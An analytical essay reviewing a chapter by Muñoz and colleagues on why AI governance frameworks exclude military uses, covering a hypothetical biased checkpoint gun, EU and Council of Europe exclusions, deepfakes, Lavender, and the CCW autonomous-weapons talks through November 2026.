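Suppose an army installs an autonomous gun at a checkpoint, programmed to fire at anyone carrying a rifle. Two thousand unarmed people pass every day, 40 of them on crutches. The software wrongly identifies a rifle once in 100,000 passages by people without crutches, but once in 5,000 by people on crutches, because the developers had few pictures of them. In a year the gun would shoot about seven people without crutches and three with them. Crutch users would make up 2 per cent of the people passing but almost 30 per cent of those shot. The software would still be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time,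 so a developer who checked only its overall accuracy would miss the problem.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is well known in statistics. It would probably be worse in a real war zone, where mines and shelling leave more people on crutches.

A security camera in a shopping centre could make the same mistake, but a guard would look at the screen and see the crutch, whereas an autonomous weapon fires without anyone checking. Civilian law also tends to require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. A military exclusion removes those duties for the weapon's developers, so unless another rule applies, nobody has to test how the weapon responds to people on crutches.

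Adding more pictures of crutches might well fix this error, but in their article on disability, Díaz Figueroa, Muñoz and their colleagues name causes that better pictures would not remove. These include bias among soldiers and police, and the barriers that people with disabilities face in getting justice and humanitarian aid during a war. They also write that people with disabilities have had no part in the international debate on these weapons.

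Muñoz also objects that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, even if the target is a combatant and the machine has identified him correctly. An army could in principle address bias by testing a weapon until it was good enough, but the dignity objection would still call for a ban.

Marijan and Muñoz propose a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that armies could use without meaningful human control. It would set rules for other autonomous weapons. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, detects people by heat and movement and can fire on them from about 800 metres. It has an unsupervised mode, which the treaty would presumably ban. Israel's Harpy circles for up to nine hours and dives into enemy radar transmitters. Since it does not target people, it could remain legal if its users kept enough control over it.

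Supporters of autonomy reply that machines could be more precise than soldiers and so spare civilians. In response, the chapter cites a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which killed an aid worker and nine other people, seven of them children, after analysts misread his movements as suspicious. But people made that mistake, so supporters of autonomy could cite the same strike. On the panel, Muñoz said more bluntly that a state that wants to protect civilians doesn't need AI to do it. That is true, but a well-tested system might still make fewer mistakes than a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint. If it did, her case against it would have to rest mainly on dignity and accountability.

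### What the laws and mandates leave out

When she wrote the chapter, the EU's AI Act was still a draft that excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The final Act of 2024 has a broader exclusion, which covers systems that anyone, including private contractors, sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same person-detection software to an airport and an army, it must still meet the Act's requirements for the airport sale. The Act also applies if a police force later buys the army's version for ordinary policing, but it never applies to the checkpoint gun.

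The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". The organisation had little choice, because its statute has excluded national defence since 1949. The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, if those activities comply with international law.

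In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and similarly limited both to the non-military domain. Governments at the first Dialogue in July 2026 could therefore discuss AI and human rights at length, but the forum had no mandate to deal with weapons.

In the chapter, Muñoz praised GPAI's work on climate and the pandemic but noted that GPAI, too, did not address AI in weapons. The gender equality project's 2023 interim report went slightly further, listing weapons among the human rights risks of AI. The project's 2024 recommendations do not deal with armed forces.

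The chapter counts UNESCO among the bodies that exclude military uses from their work on AI, but it also quotes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which states that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". So the podcast's notes go too far in claiming that AI ethics frameworks never consider machines that make such decisions. On the Computer Says Maybe panel, Muñoz made the narrower and fairer complaint that UNESCO has this recommendation but she does not see it speaking about weapons.

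She also described asking people from UNESCO and other organisations why their frameworks left out the military. They told her it was "not part of our mandate". She replied that she could read, and wanted to know the logic behind the exclusion, who benefited from it and who was harmed. Officials can't do much about their mandates, so the question is for the governments that write them.

### The case for separate treatment

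Governments can point out that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, with or without AI. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Treaties also require many states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. Civilian AI law would often be unsuitable for military use. An army could not reasonably publish an impact assessment that shows the enemy which objects its sensors fail to recognise, and civilian regulators do not have to account for soldiers lawfully killing enemy fighters. The preamble to the AI Act uses this argument when it describes international law as the more appropriate framework for military AI.

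Marijan and Muñoz reply that humanitarian law depends on human judgement and on having someone to hold responsible. If the checkpoint gun kills a man on crutches, his family might blame the people who collected the data, the programmers, the commander or the soldier who switched it on, and it is unclear how a court would choose among them. Marijan and Muñoz also consider national weapons reviews insufficient without a binding treaty.

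This reply shows that humanitarian law needs additions, but not that those additions belong in civilian AI law. The authors propose a dedicated arms treaty, which would also treat military AI separately. They differ from the governments mainly over whether AI frameworks can leave out military uses while no such treaty exists.

States also want to keep control of national security, and a broader agreement might attract fewer of them. The United States and Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on its first day, and it is hard to imagine either doing so if the text had covered their armed forces. Muñoz's counterexample is the Mine Ban Treaty, which has evidently influenced countries that never signed it. Several major military powers never joined, but the chapter cites a 2021 count of 32 countries outside the treaty that complied with most of its obligations. In 2025, however, Estonia,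 Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

The UN's scientific panel is probably the strongest candidate for a mandate that includes military AI. It assesses evidence and has no binding authority, so a chapter on military AI would not restrict any army. Including military uses was politically risky because the General Assembly set up the panel by consensus, and one or two military powers could have held up the whole resolution.

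The strongest argument against governing military AI separately is that civilian and military AI share models and suppliers. At the Mexico City panel, Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now described a $1.2 billion contract for Amazon and Google to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. She said Microsoft had announced that an internal review found no harm from its technology there, while admitting that it could not see how customers used the technology on their own systems. A regulator that examines only a supplier's civilian customers will miss such uses.

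A vendor that has to correct its person-detection software for the airport may well correct the army's version too. But the army can then retrain the model or lower the threshold for an attack, and under the exclusion nobody has to test it again.

Military systems also spread to other users. Muñoz and Díaz worry that Latin American governments would buy autonomous weapons for policing, that other governments would use them against migrants at borders, and that armed groups would smuggle them in. They quote Mexico's foreign minister, who said in 2019 that 2.2 per cent of the weapons sold in the United States end up in Mexico. The EU's rule for military systems that police later adopt would help with the policing problem, but only in the EU.

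The second half of the chapter is about deepfakes, fake images, video or audio made with AI, which make civilian and military uses even harder to separate. An army can fake an enemy leader's surrender with the same software a film student uses. The authors suggest labelling manipulated content and banning deepfakes made without the subject's consent, but the AI Act's labelling duty would not reach a system used only for military purposes. Their main example is weaker than they suggest. They describe a video of Gabon's president, released before a failed coup in 2019, as a deepfake, but later forensic analysis found no evidence that it was, though the suspicion alone seems to have done damage.

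A treaty on autonomous weapons would also leave some military AI uncovered. Muñoz distinguishes these weapons from decision-support systems, which recommend targets to a person who then decides. Her example is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. She said soldiers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a recommendation, too little time to check whether an attack was legal. The army has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants. Whichever account is right, a person approves each strike, so such a system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

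### The UN talks up to November 2026

The dedicated forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which governments have discussed them since 2014. Its members banned blinding lasers pre-emptively in 1995. Marijan and Muñoz cite that precedent against governments that call new rules premature. But the CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Its 2021 review conference produced only a mandate for ten more days of discussion.

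An expert group received a later mandate, in 2023, to draft elements of an instrument. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes growing support for a two-tier structure, in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Muñoz proposes the same structure.

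Before the November conference, countries disagreed over the timetable for treaty talks. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft treaty that year. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold took as a sign of broad support for international controls.

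Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The US largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Fifty states, including Mexico, France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate.

That is a change from what Muñoz described in 2025. She accused France, Germany, Canada and others of hiding behind Russia by supporting a treaty in public while asking for another expert panel in the talks. She wanted activists to quote these countries' disarmament statements back to them at conferences on responsible AI. By October 2026 France and Germany were at least asking for negotiations, though they risked little by asking if they expected Russia to refuse.

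The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), the Red Cross warned governments to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the final text of the talks commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument's content and legal status are still undecided, and any country can object again when the others try to make it binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

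Discussion of other military AI, including decision-support systems, is at an earlier stage. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution imposes no binding limits.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Marijan and Muñoz asked in 2021 whether governments had the will to do this. Such a treaty would not need Russia's consent, and it could ban the checkpoint gun for every country that joined. But Israel, Russia and the United States, which the chapter names as investing heavily in autonomous weapons, would very likely stay out.
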